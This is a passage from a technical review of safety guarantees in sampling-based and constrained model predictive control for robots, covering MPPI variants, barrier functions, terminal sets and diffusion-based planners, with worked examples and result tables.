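$$\omega^m = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{S^m - \min_j S^j}{\lambda}\Big), \qquad v_k \leftarrow v_k + \frac{\sum_m \omega^m \epsilon_k^m}{\sum_m \omega^m}.$$

Subtracting the lowest cost keeps the numbers manageable without changing the result. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the average favors low-cost rollouts. For three rollouts with costs 10, 11 and 14, the shares are 72%, 27% and 1% at $\lambda = 1$, but 39%, 35% and 26% at $\lambda = 10$.

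The average of safe rollouts can hit an obstacle. Suppose a robot moves forward at 1 m/s towards a pillar of radius 0.5 m, whose centre is 2 m ahead, and the planner chooses only the sideways speed. One rollout moves left at 0.5 m/s and another moves right at 0.5 m/s. Both clear the pillar, passing about 0.9 m from its centre. If their costs are equal, the planner weights them equally, and their average has a sideways speed of zero. The robot then drives straight ahead and hits the pillar after 1.5 s.

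Random rollouts rarely have exactly equal costs, but in this example the average clears the pillar only if the two costs differ by at least $1.14\lambda$.

Yin, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Beyond the Horizon*, prove that the average is safe if the safe input sequences form a convex set, meaning any mixture of two safe sequences is also safe. They call this assumption unrealistic because obstacles often break it.

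### Penalties, reshaped samples and filters

The simplest way to make MPPI avoid danger is to add a large fixed cost for every unsafe state in a rollout. This ignores anything that happens after the horizon. Shield-MPPI, the 2023 method, instead penalises violations of the barrier condition:

$$C\,\max\{(1-\gamma)\,h(x_{k-1}) - h(x_k),\ 0\}.$$

A rollout that moves quickly towards the edge of the track now receives a higher penalty, even if it is still on the track at the end of the horizon.

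The penalty does not ensure that the average satisfies the condition, so Shield-MPPI then repairs the averaged sequence. It simulates the first $N$ inputs and moves them along the gradient of

$$\sum_{k} \min\{h(x_{k+1}) - (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k),\ 0\},$$

which is zero when no violation remains. To stay fast enough, the repair runs for a fixed number of steps, whether or not it has finished. Yin and colleagues accordingly call it a heuristic. In the pillar example it would do nothing, because on the centre line a small sideways movement does not change $h$ to first order.

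Shield-MPPI was tested in a simulation of AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale racing car, with random disturbances and a deliberately poor cost function. A crash means the car hit the boundary and stopped, and a collision means it scraped the boundary and kept going.

| Controller | Crash rate | Collisions per lap | Average speed, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield-MPPI | 0.02 | 0.13 | 5.04 |
| Stochastic predictive control with covariance steering | 0.08 | 0.14 | 4.72 |
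| Risk-aware MPPI | 0.15 | 0.38 | 5.13 |
| MPPI with perfect tracking | 0.31 | 0.74 | 4.94 |
| MPPI | 0.46 | 1.02 | 4.90 |

With the hypothetical perfect-tracking controller, the car always reaches the predicted next state, whatever the disturbance. It still crashed in 31% of runs, so the poor cost function must have caused many of the crashes.

On the real car, Shield-MPPI averaged 4.61 m/s with 20 rollouts on a CPU. MPPI averaged 2.60 m/s with 20 rollouts and 4.30 m/s with 10,000 on a GPU. Yin and colleagues observed no collisions in these experiments. In simulation, the repair helped most with few rollouts and a short horizon.

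MPPI-CBF, the earlier method of Tao and colleagues, changes the random samples themselves. At every step of every rollout, it looks for the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ closest to the original ones such that a sampled input satisfies the barrier condition with high probability:

$$A\mu - c\,A\Sigma A^\top \ge -\alpha(h(x)) - \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x), \qquad A = \nabla h(x)^\top g(x).$$

Here $c$ depends on the required probability, which was 99.8% in the tests. Near an obstacle, the planner samples from a narrower or shifted distribution. The probability applies to each step, so over 20 steps up to 4% of rollouts may violate the condition at some point. The formula is also inexact because its margin grows with the variance of $Au$ when it should grow with the standard deviation, so a given $c$ corresponds to 99.8% at only one noise level.

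In the MPPI-CBF simulations, a wheeled robot with controllable speed and turning rate had to steer around obstacles. With a single obstacle, MPPI-CBF kept a wider margin than MPPI and took about the same number of steps. In a narrow passage between three obstacles, MPPI-CBF reached the goal faster with both 50 and 100 rollouts, even though MPPI had twice the horizon. Most of MPPI's rollouts hit an obstacle and contributed almost nothing to the average.

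The barrier in these tests depends only on position, so the turning rate does not appear in the condition. The barrier can therefore slow the robot down but cannot steer it, and the planner has to find the turn through random sampling. The method also takes a lot of computation because each adjustment requires a semidefinite program, which is harder to solve than a quadratic program. With 100 rollouts of 20 steps, the planner has to solve 2,000 of these programs per control cycle.

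Rabiee and Hoagg (2024), in *Guaranteed-Safe MPPI Through Composite Control Barrier Functions for Efficient Sampling*, object that a penalty lets the planner accept small violations in exchange for better performance, and that it is hard to tune for several constraints. In their method, GS-MPPI, the one-step safety filter becomes part of the simulated robot:

1. The planner samples a sequence of desired inputs.
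2. At each simulated step, the filter corrects the desired input, and the model moves forward under the corrected one.
3. The planner scores the rollouts and updates its guess as usual.
4. It sends the first desired input of the cheapest rollout to the robot.
5. The same filter corrects this input during execution, at shorter intervals than in the simulation.

Step 4 avoids the averaging problem, so in the pillar example the robot would go either left or right. The planner uses the average only as the starting guess for the next cycle. Because the filter is the same in simulation and execution, the rollout with the lowest objective value is a good prediction of what the robot will do.

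The filter needs a closed-form solution because it runs at every step of every rollout. Rabiee and Hoagg obtain one by using a smooth minimum to merge all constraints into a single barrier (the discussion of strictness covers the safe states this excludes). They simulated a ground robot with nine constraints: six obstacles, an outer wall and two speed limits. With 1,000 rollouts of 20 steps, the robot reached four goals without violating any constraint. They did not compare GS-MPPI with other planners or run it on a real robot.

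### Learning a barrier that looks past the horizon

Shield-MPPI's barrier for the racetrack depends only on the distance from the centre line, so its value is the same whatever the car's speed. Neural Shield-MPPI, the 2025 method, replaces it with a barrier learned from driving. The method is part of the Neural Shield-VIMPC framework, which covers MPPI and related controllers.

Let $\ell(x)$ again measure the distance to danger, and let $\pi$ be any controller. The policy value function is the smallest distance that occurs if $\pi$ drives from $x_0$ for ever:

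$$V^\pi(x_0) = \min_{k\ge 0}\ \ell(x_k).$$

This is a backup barrier that uses a whole controller as the evading manoeuvre. While $\pi$ is in control, $V^\pi$ cannot decrease, because the minimum covers fewer states at each step. $\pi$ therefore satisfies the discrete barrier condition for any $\gamma$ wherever $V^\pi \ge 0$.

Nobody can simulate an infinite future from every state, so Yin and colleagues train a neural network $V_\theta$ on recorded steps. For each step from $x_k$ to $x_{k+1}$, the training target is

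$$\min\big\{\ell(x_k),\ (1-\beta)\,\ell(x_k) + \beta\,V_\theta(x_{k+1})\big\}, \qquad 0<\beta<1.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a constant equal to the lowest value of $\ell$ would also satisfy the equation, and the network could learn that constant. Setting $\beta < 1$ rules this out but makes the barrier value too high when danger is distant. Suppose a crash in $n$ steps is unavoidable, and $\ell$ is $1$ before the crash and $-1$ at the crash. The discounted value is then $1 - 2\beta^n$. At $\beta = 0.9$, this is positive when the crash is seven or more steps away, so the barrier labels the state as safe even though the crash is unavoidable.

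The final barrier is the smaller of $\ell$ and $V_\theta$, so network errors cannot make a state that already violates the constraint look safe, though they can still hide that a violation has become unavoidable. Yin and colleagues also put a jump in $\ell$ at the edge of the track so that small errors would not shift the learned edge.

They used Shield-MPPI as the controller $\pi$. The learned barrier therefore marks the states from which Shield-MPPI would have stayed on the track, and the new planner tries to stay in those states. This explains how the new planner can outperform Shield-MPPI. However, the proof assumes that $\pi$ always chooses the same input in the same state, whereas Shield-MPPI samples at random.

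With an exact barrier, each safe state has an input that leads to another safe state, so a short horizon is enough. (A terminal set serves the same purpose.) Yin and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone flying through a low, narrow corridor. With Neural Shield-MPPI, the drone never crashed at any horizon, even one of 10 steps, while Shield-MPPI avoided crashes consistently only with longer horizons. In the 10-step runs, the drone using Neural Shield-MPPI started to descend before any rollout reached the obstacle, while the one using Shield-MPPI kept flying towards it.

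### Reusing failed rollouts

A stricter barrier leaves fewer useful rollouts. If half the inputs are unsafe at each step, only one in 32,768 rollouts stays safe for 15 steps. Neural Shield-MPPI therefore resamples during the simulation. After each step, it moves every rollout that has violated the condition to the current state of a randomly chosen safe one. Each moved rollout then continues with its own random inputs. If all rollouts have violated the condition, none moves, and the penalty still favours those with smaller violations.

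Yin and colleagues analyse this half-unsafe case. Without resampling, the variance of the estimated input is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{2^H}{3} - \frac14\right),$$

or about 364 for $M = 30$ and $H = 15$, although the inputs lie between $-1$ and 1. With resampling, the variance bound grows by a factor of at most $1/(1-2^{-M})$ per step, which for 30 rollouts is 1 plus about a billionth. The analysis leaves out the division by total weight that MPPI performs, so MPPI's error would not reach 364, but its average would still rest on hardly any safe rollouts.

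In the racing simulation, resampling let Shield-MPPI reach the same collision rate with 40 rollouts as it had with 190, and cut collisions by 74% with 50 rollouts. The following results come from a laptop processor, with a target speed of 12 m/s, 30 rollouts and a 15-step horizon. The cross-entropy method (CEM) gives equal weight to the lowest-cost rollouts and discards the rest.

| Controller | Crash rate | Collision rate | Control cycles per second |
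|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Shield-MPPI | 0.04 | 0.06 | 74 |
| Shield-MPPI | 0.46 | 0.70 | 107 |
| MPPI | 0.98 | 1.00 | 130 |
| CEM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88 |

Shield-MPPI's crash rate was only 0.02 in the 2023 test, but it used 10,000 rollouts and drove at about 5 m/s in that test. On a track with obstacles, adding resampling to Shield-MPPI helped a great deal, but Neural Shield-MPPI still did better, so the learned barrier also contributes. With random disturbances, almost every controller touched the boundary in almost every run, but Neural Shield-MPPI hardly ever crashed.

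Yin and colleagues then ran the real car on a dirt track with a cost function that rewarded collisions. MPPI drove into the nearest boundary, and Shield-MPPI crashed at the first turn. Neural Shield-MPPI completed 10 laps without a collision, although the car weaved as the cost pulled it towards the edges. In a second test with an excessive target speed, MPPI crashed at the second turn and Shield-MPPI at the seventh, while Neural Shield-MPPI did not crash. They give no crash rates for the real car, so these runs don't establish how often each controller would crash.

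### Denoising with a known model

Rollouts can also take the place of the neural network in a diffusion planner. He, Shaoul and Li (2026), in *Model-Based Diffusion Optimal Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, start from a plan of pure noise and refine it over $K$ sampling steps, like Diffuser, but without any training data. Each step has four parts:

1. The planner draws $M$ candidate input sequences around the current plan, with less noise at each sampling step.
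2. It simulates each candidate and corrects inputs that would violate the barrier condition.
3. It weights the resulting rollouts by $e^{-J/\lambda}$, where $J$ is the cost, and averages them.
4. It uses this average to update the plan.

He and colleagues describe the update as following an estimated gradient of the plan's probability. If their estimate is substituted into their update rule, the old plan cancels out and the new plan is the average times a constant. The method is therefore close to running MPPI $K$ times with shrinking noise. Early rollouts can spread over several routes, and later ones refine a single route.

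The correction in part 2 uses the barrier in physical time. Let $\bar u_k$ be the proposed input, $\hat x_{k+1}$ the state it leads to, $B$ the matrix that maps a small change of input to a change of the next state, and $a = B^\top\nabla h(\hat x_{k+1})$. If $h(\hat x_{k+1}) < (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k)$, the planner applies

$$u_k = \bar u_k + \frac{(1-\gamma)\,h(x_k) - h(\hat x_{k+1})}{\|a\|^2}\,a .$$

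This correction is the smallest change that satisfies a linear estimate of the condition. With several obstacles, the planner makes one such correction for each violated constraint, and a later correction can undo an earlier one.

For teams of robots, He and colleagues combine the planner with conflict-based search. Each robot first plans alone. If two robots collide at some instant, the search creates two branches. In each branch, one of the two robots replans with an additional barrier that requires it to stay out of a small sphere around the other's position at that instant. The search continues until a branch has no collisions.

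The method handled up to 20 robots of radius 0.05 on maps 2 units wide, and up to 40 on larger maps. He and colleagues report that it planned 5 to 10 times faster than MMD-CBS, which uses the same search with a trained diffusion model. With eight robots swapping places across a circle, it planned in 37 s, compared with 271 s for MMD-CBS. The gap was smaller in denser traffic. With 14 robots crossing an empty map, the times were 71 s and 170 s. A grid-based search was faster in both cases, but it restricts the robots to moves on a grid.

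In a single-robot test with a narrow gap, all of the method's candidate trajectories got through without a collision. On the harder of two maps, fewer than 1% of the candidates from MPPI and CEM did.

The planner performed worse on maps with randomly placed obstacles, where it sometimes returned no valid plan. Extra sampling steps helped in open space but hurt in tight spaces, where repeated corrections pushed the paths against the obstacles. The main experiments also let the planner set each robot's velocity directly, so the robots needed no braking distance. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the method copes with inertia, which is one of the main arguments for using rollouts. Each run produced one complete plan, and He and colleagues leave replanning during execution to future work.

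### What each guarantee assumes

| Method | What the proof covers | Model | Time step | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield-MPPI | Safety if every executed input satisfies the condition, which the repair may not achieve | Known, with gradients | Discrete; nothing between steps | Some allowed input must satisfy the condition |
| MPPI-CBF | Each sampled input, with a set probability | Known, linear in the input | Continuous condition, simulated in 0.05 s steps | The input must appear in the first derivative |
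| GS-MPPI | The robot's actual motion | Known, linear in the input, no input limits | Continuous; no margin for the step size | The input must be able to raise $h$ at the edge wherever the robot would otherwise leave |
| Neural Shield-MPPI | The exact value function, and the average if safe inputs form a convex set | Any simulator | Discrete; nothing between steps | Exact, whereas the trained network is approximate |
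| Model-based diffusion | Every state of each rollout | Known, with gradients | Discrete, with a margin for the linear estimate | Some input must satisfy all conditions at every step |

Shield-MPPI's racetrack barrier does not meet its own requirement. In the 2025 paper's AutoRally model, the car's next position depends on its current speed and heading, so steering cannot change the next value of $h$. Near the track edge at high speed, the condition may therefore be impossible to satisfy. The penalty is still useful because steering affects later states in the rollout.

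GS-MPPI has the strongest guarantee, but that guarantee assumes the filter acts continuously. In the simulated rollouts, the filter lets $h$ fall by about 5% per 0.1 s step. Where $h$ is concave, as at the wall around the arena, the actual drop can be larger than the filter calculates.

He and colleagues prove that each rollout is safe and then treat the returned plan as safe too, although it is an average of the rollouts. In practice the average is close to the rollouts, because the noise in the last sampling step has a standard deviation of only about 0.003 and the final rollouts are almost identical. Ordinary MPPI lacks this protection because it keeps its noise level constant. But a planner that already simulates hundreds of rollouts can easily simulate the average too and, if it is unsafe, execute the best-scoring safe rollout instead.

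## The case for constrained model predictive control

Constrained model predictive control (MPC) replaces MPPI's random search with a numerical solver, which adjusts the inputs to find a plan that satisfies the dynamics, input limits and safety constraints and has a low objective value. Its supporters also require the plan to end in a state from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. If the model is right, one such plan guarantees that another will exist at every later step.

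### Why one safe plan leads to the next

At each step, the controller measures $x_0$ and solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}}\quad & \phi(x_H)+\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} q(x_k,u_k)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{k+1}=F(x_k,u_k),\quad u_k\in\mathcal U,\quad h(x_k)\ge 0\quad\text{for } k=0,\dots,H-1,\\
& x_H\in S_f .
\end{aligned}$$

$F$ is the dynamics model, $\mathcal U$ is the set of inputs that the motors can deliver, and $q$ and $\phi$ are costs. Every state in the terminal set $S_f$ must be safe, and $S_f$ must be forward invariant under a controller $\pi_f$, meaning that at every state $x$ in $S_f$, the input $\pi_f(x)$ is allowed and keeps the next state in $S_f$.

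Recursive feasibility follows by shifting the old plan. Suppose the program has a solution $u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}$ with states $x_0,\dots,x_H$. The robot applies $u_0$ and, if the model is exact, arrives at $x_1$. For the next program, consider the sequence

$$u_1,\ u_2,\ \dots,\ u_{H-1},\ \pi_f(x_H).$$

Its first $H-1$ inputs lead through $x_2,\dots,x_H$, as before. The states $x_1$ to $x_{H-1}$ satisfied the safety constraint in the old program, and $x_H$ is safe because it lies in $S_f$. The last input is allowed and takes the robot from $x_H$ to another state in $S_f$. The sequence therefore satisfies every constraint of the new program, so the new program has a solution. By induction, so does every later program, and every state that the robot visits is safe.

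This proof does not depend on the cost function, so the robot is still safe if the solver stops early or returns a mediocre plan, as long as the plan meets the constraints.

The main practical objection to MPC is that with obstacles or nonlinear dynamics the program is usually nonconvex, so a solver can fail to find a solution that exists or run out of time. But the shifted sequence is available before the solver starts. The solver can use it as a starting point, and the robot can execute it if the solver returns nothing.

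### The braking car with a short horizon

The car from the discussion of one-step filters travels at 4 m/s, brakes at up to 2 m/s² and needs 4 m to stop. If its planner has a 1 s horizon and no terminal set, it can find a plan that is safe over that horizon from as close as 3 m to the wall, because the car covers 3 m in one second of full braking. That plan ends at the wall with the car still moving at 2 m/s.

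From 3.5 m, the first program has a solution. If the car brakes fully from the start, after $t$ seconds it is $3.5 - 4t + t^2$ metres from the wall, and another second of braking would cover $3 - 2t$ metres. The two are equal at $t \approx 0.29$ s. After that no safe plan exists, and the car hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. If the car holds its speed at first, the program becomes infeasible after only 0.125 s.

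A stationary car can stay where it is, so the states at rest in front of the wall form a valid terminal set. If the plan must end in this set, the horizon has to be at least 2 s, the time the car needs to stop from 4 m/s. With a horizon of exactly 2 s, the car would have to start braking at once, however far away the wall was. One extra step of 0.1 s lets it hold 4 m/s until the wall is near.

| Horizon | Requirement on the last state | Nearest distance with a plan at 4 m/s | What happens |
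|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | None | 3 m | Accepts a start at 3.5 m and then hits the wall |
| 1 s | At rest | None | Rejects every speed above 2 m/s |
| 2.1 s | At rest | 4 m | Stops in time |
| 1 s | $d \ge v^2/4$ | 4 m | Stops in time |

The last row uses the stopping-distance barrier as the terminal set, which allows a short horizon but requires the designer to know the formula. With the longer horizon, the designer only has to know that a parked car is safe, and the solver computes the stopping distance.

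### Finding a terminal set

Like a valid barrier, the terminal set $S_f$ must describe states from which safety can last under limited inputs, so critics of MPC can object that it is just as hard to find. But $S_f$ can be much smaller than the set a barrier describes, because the program accepts every state from which the robot can safely reach $S_f$ within $H$ steps. A longer horizon makes up for a small terminal set, but it also makes the program larger.

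In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) suggest basing the safe set on regions around stable steady states, terminal sets from classical MPC, or expert knowledge of the system. A wheeled robot among fixed obstacles can stay safe by standing still, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop and would need something like a holding circle. If other vehicles are moving, a parked car is safe only if they avoid it. Where no simple set exists, the learned barrier of Neural Shield-MPPI is an alternative, but the guarantee then depends on the network.

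### Barrier conditions along the horizon

A plain distance constraint has no effect until a plan reaches the obstacle, so a robot with a short planning horizon turns late. Zeng and colleagues replace the constraint $h(x_k) \ge 0$ with the discrete barrier condition at every step of the plan, which limits the robot's approach while it is still further from the obstacle. Their controller is close to a one-step barrier controller when the horizon is $H = 1$, and almost the same as MPC with distance constraints when the decay rate is $\gamma = 1$.

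They tested it on a simulated point robot with limited acceleration, which had to pass a round obstacle of radius 1.5 m on its way to a goal. Each step lasted 0.2 s. Control effort is the integral of the squared input over the run.

| Constraint | $H$ | Closest distance to obstacle | Control effort | Mean solving time, ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 5 | 1.483 | 7.62 | 28 |
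| Barrier, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 5 | 0.791 | 7.46 | 28 |
| Barrier, $\gamma = 0.3$ | 5 | 0.441 | 8.31 | 28 |
| Barrier, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 5 | 0.110 | 8.81 | 28 |
| Distance | 5 | No solution near the obstacle | – | – |
| Distance | 7 | 0.000 | 9.10 | 33 |
| Distance | 15 | 0.000 | 8.54 | 48 |
| Distance | 30 | 0.000 | 8.53 | 62 |

The distance-constrained controller with $H = 5$ steps of 0.2 s had the same 1 s horizon as the braking car and failed in much the same way. By the time the obstacle appeared in the plan, the controller could no longer avoid it. At the same horizon, the barrier kept the program solvable for every $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.5.

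Zeng and colleagues report that a barrier with $H = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.25$ behaves like distance constraints with $H = 7$. The two are similar in when the robot starts to turn, but not in clearance. The barrier runs at $\gamma = 0.2$ and $0.3$ stayed well clear of the obstacle, while the distance-constrained robot touched its edge. The barrier also saves little computation time at these horizons, taking 28 ms against 33 ms, with standard deviations above 10 ms. The saving becomes substantial only when the distance constraints use longer horizons, and even at $H = 30$ the distance-constrained robot stayed close to the obstacle.

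Looking further ahead also helped the robot complete its task. At $\gamma = 0.4$, it reached its goal in the time allowed with $H = 8$ but not with $H = 1$. In a second simulation, a racing car with $H = 12$ that replanned ten times a second overtook two slower cars, one on each side.

Zeng and colleagues write that a fixed $\gamma$ generally gives only pointwise feasibility, not recursive feasibility. Their program allows a terminal set, but they do not require the robot to be able to stay in it. If it can, the shifting proof needs only the added condition that the terminal action $\pi_f(x_H)$ satisfies the barrier condition. A robot that stands still among fixed obstacles always satisfies it, because $h$ stays constant and non-negative.

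### Using the program as a filter

Replacing the cost with $\|u_0 - u_{\text{plan}}\|$ turns the same program into a predictive safety filter, which Wabersich and Zeilinger developed for reinforcement learning. The filter accepts the planner's next input if a backup plan can still bring the robot safely into $S_f$ afterward. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the input that allows such a backup plan.

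With a 2.1 s horizon, the filter lets the planner keep the car at 4 m/s until the wall is 4.4 m away. One more step at that speed would leave less than the 4 m needed to stop, so the filter then brakes. The one-step filter with $h = d - v^2/4$ and $\gamma = 1$ behaved almost identically, but it required someone to derive that barrier. Unlike a backup barrier, the backup plan can use different manoeuvres, so a solver with a steering model may find a swerve.

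Wabersich and Zeilinger also specify what happens when the program has no solution. Their terminal set is more general than the one in the proof above. Once the system is in $S_f$, a known controller must keep it safe forever, but the system may leave $S_f$ in the process. The shifted plan may then end outside $S_f$, so the full program can become infeasible even with a perfect model. When it does, the filter shortens the horizon by one step, and the rest of the old plan is a solution to this shorter program. If the full program remains infeasible, the horizon keeps shrinking until the robot is in $S_f$ and the known controller takes over.

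That procedure covers a failure of the program, but the robot may also reach a state that the model did not predict, where even the old plan is unsafe. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second program for this case. It penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints slightly along the plan and put a control barrier function at its end. They prove that the minimum penalty then acts as a barrier function itself. The controller reduces this penalty, which brings the system back towards the states where the original filter works.

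This kind of filter guarantees that the robot stays safe, but not that it settles down. The one-step filter that made a stable car spin shows why one might want both. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) add a limit on a second cost, which measures how far the planned states and inputs are from a target. At each step, the limit falls by at least a fixed share of the current cost. It must not fall below the cost of the candidate plan for the next step, because the program could then have no solution. They prove that, under these conditions, the system converges to the target whatever inputs the planner proposes. They also extend the method to a moving reference and demonstrate it on a driver-assistance task.

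### Barriers on a whole plan

Solving a nonlinear program from scratch at every step is slow, and consecutive plans are usually similar. Vahs, Cabral Muchacho and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Invariance in Trajectory Spaces for Safety-critical Control*, therefore treat the current plan as a single moving point, with coordinates

$$z = (x_0,\ u_0,\ u_1,\ \dots,\ u_{H-1}).$$

The first coordinate moves as the robot moves. The controller chooses how fast to change each planned input, $\dot u_k = v_k$. For every predicted state $x_k$ along the plan, it then imposes

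$$\frac{d}{dt}\,h(x_k) \ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x_k)\big),$$

where $t$ is physical time and $x_k$ changes because both the robot's state and the planned inputs change. This condition is linear in the rates $v_k$, so a single quadratic program updates the whole plan.

Unlike SafeDiffuser's waypoints, the predicted states follow from the inputs through the dynamics, and the robot is already driving while the plan changes.

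In one simulation, a drone moving in a vertical plane followed a circle that lay partly outside a permitted rectangle. The comparison methods were the one-step barrier filter and nonlinear MPC, and both planning methods used a 0.2 s horizon.

| Controller | Tracking error, m | Computation, ms | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier on the whole plan | 0.157 | 3.2 | 0 |
| One-step barrier filter | 0.270 | 1.2 | 0 |
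| Nonlinear MPC | 0.153 | 98.3 | 27 |

MPC violated the constraints by at most 0.09 mm. This happened because its optimization problem sometimes had no solution, so Vahs and colleagues had to allow violations with a penalty. In a second test with 30 round obstacles, their method and MPC both reached the goal within 8 s, but MPC cut into an obstacle by up to 2.6 cm. One-step filters with two different settings got stuck.

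The safety proof for the new method assumes that its quadratic program always has a solution. Vahs and colleagues state the exact condition for this but do not show that their robots meet it. The program also has no terminal set, so with a 1 s horizon the braking car could run out of solutions as it did before. The guarantee also requires the controller to update the plan continuously. Long horizons cause numerical trouble because a small change to an early input can greatly affect the last state.

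Safari and Hoagg (2026), in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, solve the feasibility problem by letting the plan get shorter. Let $\hat x_t$ be the predicted state at time $t$ of a plan of length $T$, and let $\delta$ be the point on the plan at which the robot's remaining prediction starts. They use two barrier functions,

$$\psi_{\text{path}} = \min_{\delta\le t\le T} h(\hat x_t), \qquad \psi_{\text{end}} = h_f(\hat x_T),$$

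where $h_f$ is a valid barrier for a small backup set. The first is non-negative if the rest of the plan is safe, and the second if the plan ends in the backup set. At each instant, a quadratic program chooses the input to apply, the change to the plan and the rate at which $\delta$ moves. (Safari and Hoagg write $\gamma$ for $\delta$; it has nothing to do with the decay rate.)

This program always has a solution, which is to keep the plan unchanged, apply its current input and let $\delta$ advance at the speed of real time. The predicted trajectory then stays the same, so $\psi_{\text{end}}$ is constant, and $\psi_{\text{path}}$ cannot fall because its minimum covers a shrinking part of that trajectory. This is the shifting proof in continuous time, except that the plan gets shorter, whereas the earlier proof appends a terminal action. If $\delta$ reaches $T$, the robot is in the backup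 set and a backup controller takes over. The method has no guaranteed way to return to a full-length plan after that, though Safari and Hoagg offer a practical procedure. A penalty on increasing $\delta$ makes shortening the plan a last resort, and in the run they show in detail, $\delta$ stayed near zero.

They tested the method, FlowBarrier, on a simulated wheeled robot driving among 46 round obstacles inside a square wall. The robot could brake at 2 m/s², so they used $h_f = h - v^2/4$, which makes the same allowance for stopping as the car's barrier. All methods had a 4 s horizon and the same cost function. NMPC is nonlinear MPC with the backup set as its terminal set. In the other two methods, an iterative planner proposed inputs and a separate filter corrected them.

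| Method | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Violated safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowBarrier | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| NMPC with terminal set | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Planner with one-step barrier filter | 37 | 55 | 8 |
| Planner with backup-barrier filter | 44 | 55 | 0 |

Each method had 100 runs, although the counts in the last row add up to 99. The eight violations happened when the one-step filter's quadratic program had no solution. The two methods that combined planning and safety in one program reached the goal about twice as often as the filtered planners. The two groups also used different solvers, so the filters may not account for all of that difference.

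The second row matters as much as the first to the general case for MPC, because ordinary MPC with a terminal set never violated the constraint in execution and reached the goal almost as often as FlowBarrier. FlowBarrier was faster, and it was the only method whose predicted trajectories were also safe in every run. Its computation grows linearly with the number of state variables. Safari and Hoagg acknowledge that the guarantees require exact knowledge of the robot and its surroundings, and that unknown or moving obstacles can break them.

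### A learned model proposes and MPC enforces

The two best methods in that test each still got stuck in at least 12 runs. This kind of solver improves the plan it starts with, so it can keep refining a route into a dead end. A generative model can generate several complete routes for the solver to start from. An earlier planner, DPCC (diffusion predictive control with constraints), combined the two by using MPC to correct the plan during denoising.

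Sayar and colleagues object that this fails when the diffusion model supplies a poor starting point, because the solver may then not find a feasible plan within its allotted iterations. The risk is greatest when obstacles lie across the paths in the training data. Their own planner, D-SafeMPC, prepares the plan before the solver sees it. Each of its 20 denoising steps can have three parts:

1. The diffusion model proposes a less noisy plan.
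2. The planner nudges the planned inputs along two gradients. One improves the discrete barrier condition, and the other brings the robot closer to the goal.
3. MPC finds the nearest plan that obeys the dynamics and keeps $h \ge 0$ at every state, and passes it to the next denoising step.

Only the third part enforces the constraints, because the second is soft guidance. The planner skips this guidance in the first few steps, when the plan is mostly noise, and uses MPC only in the last ten steps. The MPC program assumes that the future positions of all moving obstacles are known for the whole horizon.

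The tests used a simulated Franka arm in one scene with fixed obstacles and three with moving ones. The table gives the share of trials in which the arm reached the goal and satisfied every constraint. CoBL uses barrier and goal guidance without MPC. Post-processing applies MPC to the finished plan, here with tightened constraints. For DPCC, the table shows the best of six variants in each scene.

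| Planner | Fixed obstacles | Moving, scene 1 | Moving, scene 2 | Moving, scene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-SafeMPC | 80% | 100% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| DPCC, best variant | 90% | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Post-processing | 70% | 75% | 60% | 70% |
| CoBL | 5% | 10% | 77.5% | 80% |
| Diffuser | 5% | 20% | 17.5% | 32.5% |

In scenes with moving obstacles, the results support the argument about starting points. With fixed obstacles, D-SafeMPC did slightly worse than the best DPCC variant, but the rates come from ten random seeds with standard deviations of about 0.3, so the order could easily be due to chance. CoBL reached the goal in every fixed-obstacle trial but satisfied all the constraints in only 5%. In the last two scenes, CoBL came much closer to D-SafeMPC, so the MPC step contributed less there.

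D-SafeMPC also needed less time per decision than the other MPC-based planners, which Sayar and colleagues attribute to the better starting points. They also ran the planner on a real arm among fixed obstacles, with the arm's dynamic limits scaled down to 5%, but give no success rates for that experiment.

The MPC program in D-SafeMPC has no terminal set, so the shifting proof does not apply to it.

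In *Robot Path Planning via Flow Matching with Safety and Adaptivity*, Holzmann, Pfefferkorn and colleagues derive a terminal condition from the learned path. Their flow model generates a batch of paths without timing, and the planner selects one that avoids the known obstacles. MPC then decides how fast to move along it and when to deviate. Each MPC plan must end in a set chosen to bring the robot back to the path. If a sensor detects a new obstacle, the robot can slow down or go round it without a new path from the flow model.

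If the new obstacle is so large that the robot cannot get back to the path within the horizon, the program has no solution. The controller then lengthens the horizon step by step, for instance to 1.2 and then 1.5 times its normal length, until a detour fits. After a large detour, the planner adds some noise to the latest MPC plan and lets the flow model finish from there, which gives new paths close to the robot's current motion. Holzmann and colleagues call the horizon extension a heuristic that is hard to verify formally, and they report no experiments. A longer horizon helps only if a safe detour exists, so the program still has no solution when an obstacle appears within the robot's stopping distance and there is no way around it.

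## Does a plan that satisfies the constraints stay safe when executed?

SafeDiffuser, SafeFlowMatcher and ASAP can all produce plans in which every waypoint is safe. A robot that tries to follow such a plan can still leave the safe set, for four reasons.

The plan may describe a motion that no control input can produce. For example, it may require a car to stop faster than its brakes allow. A local trap is a more extreme case, in which the plan jumps from one side of an obstacle to the other, which no robot can do.

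The controller may track the plan badly. If a plan passes 10 cm from a pillar and the robot strays 15 cm from the plan, the robot can hit the pillar.

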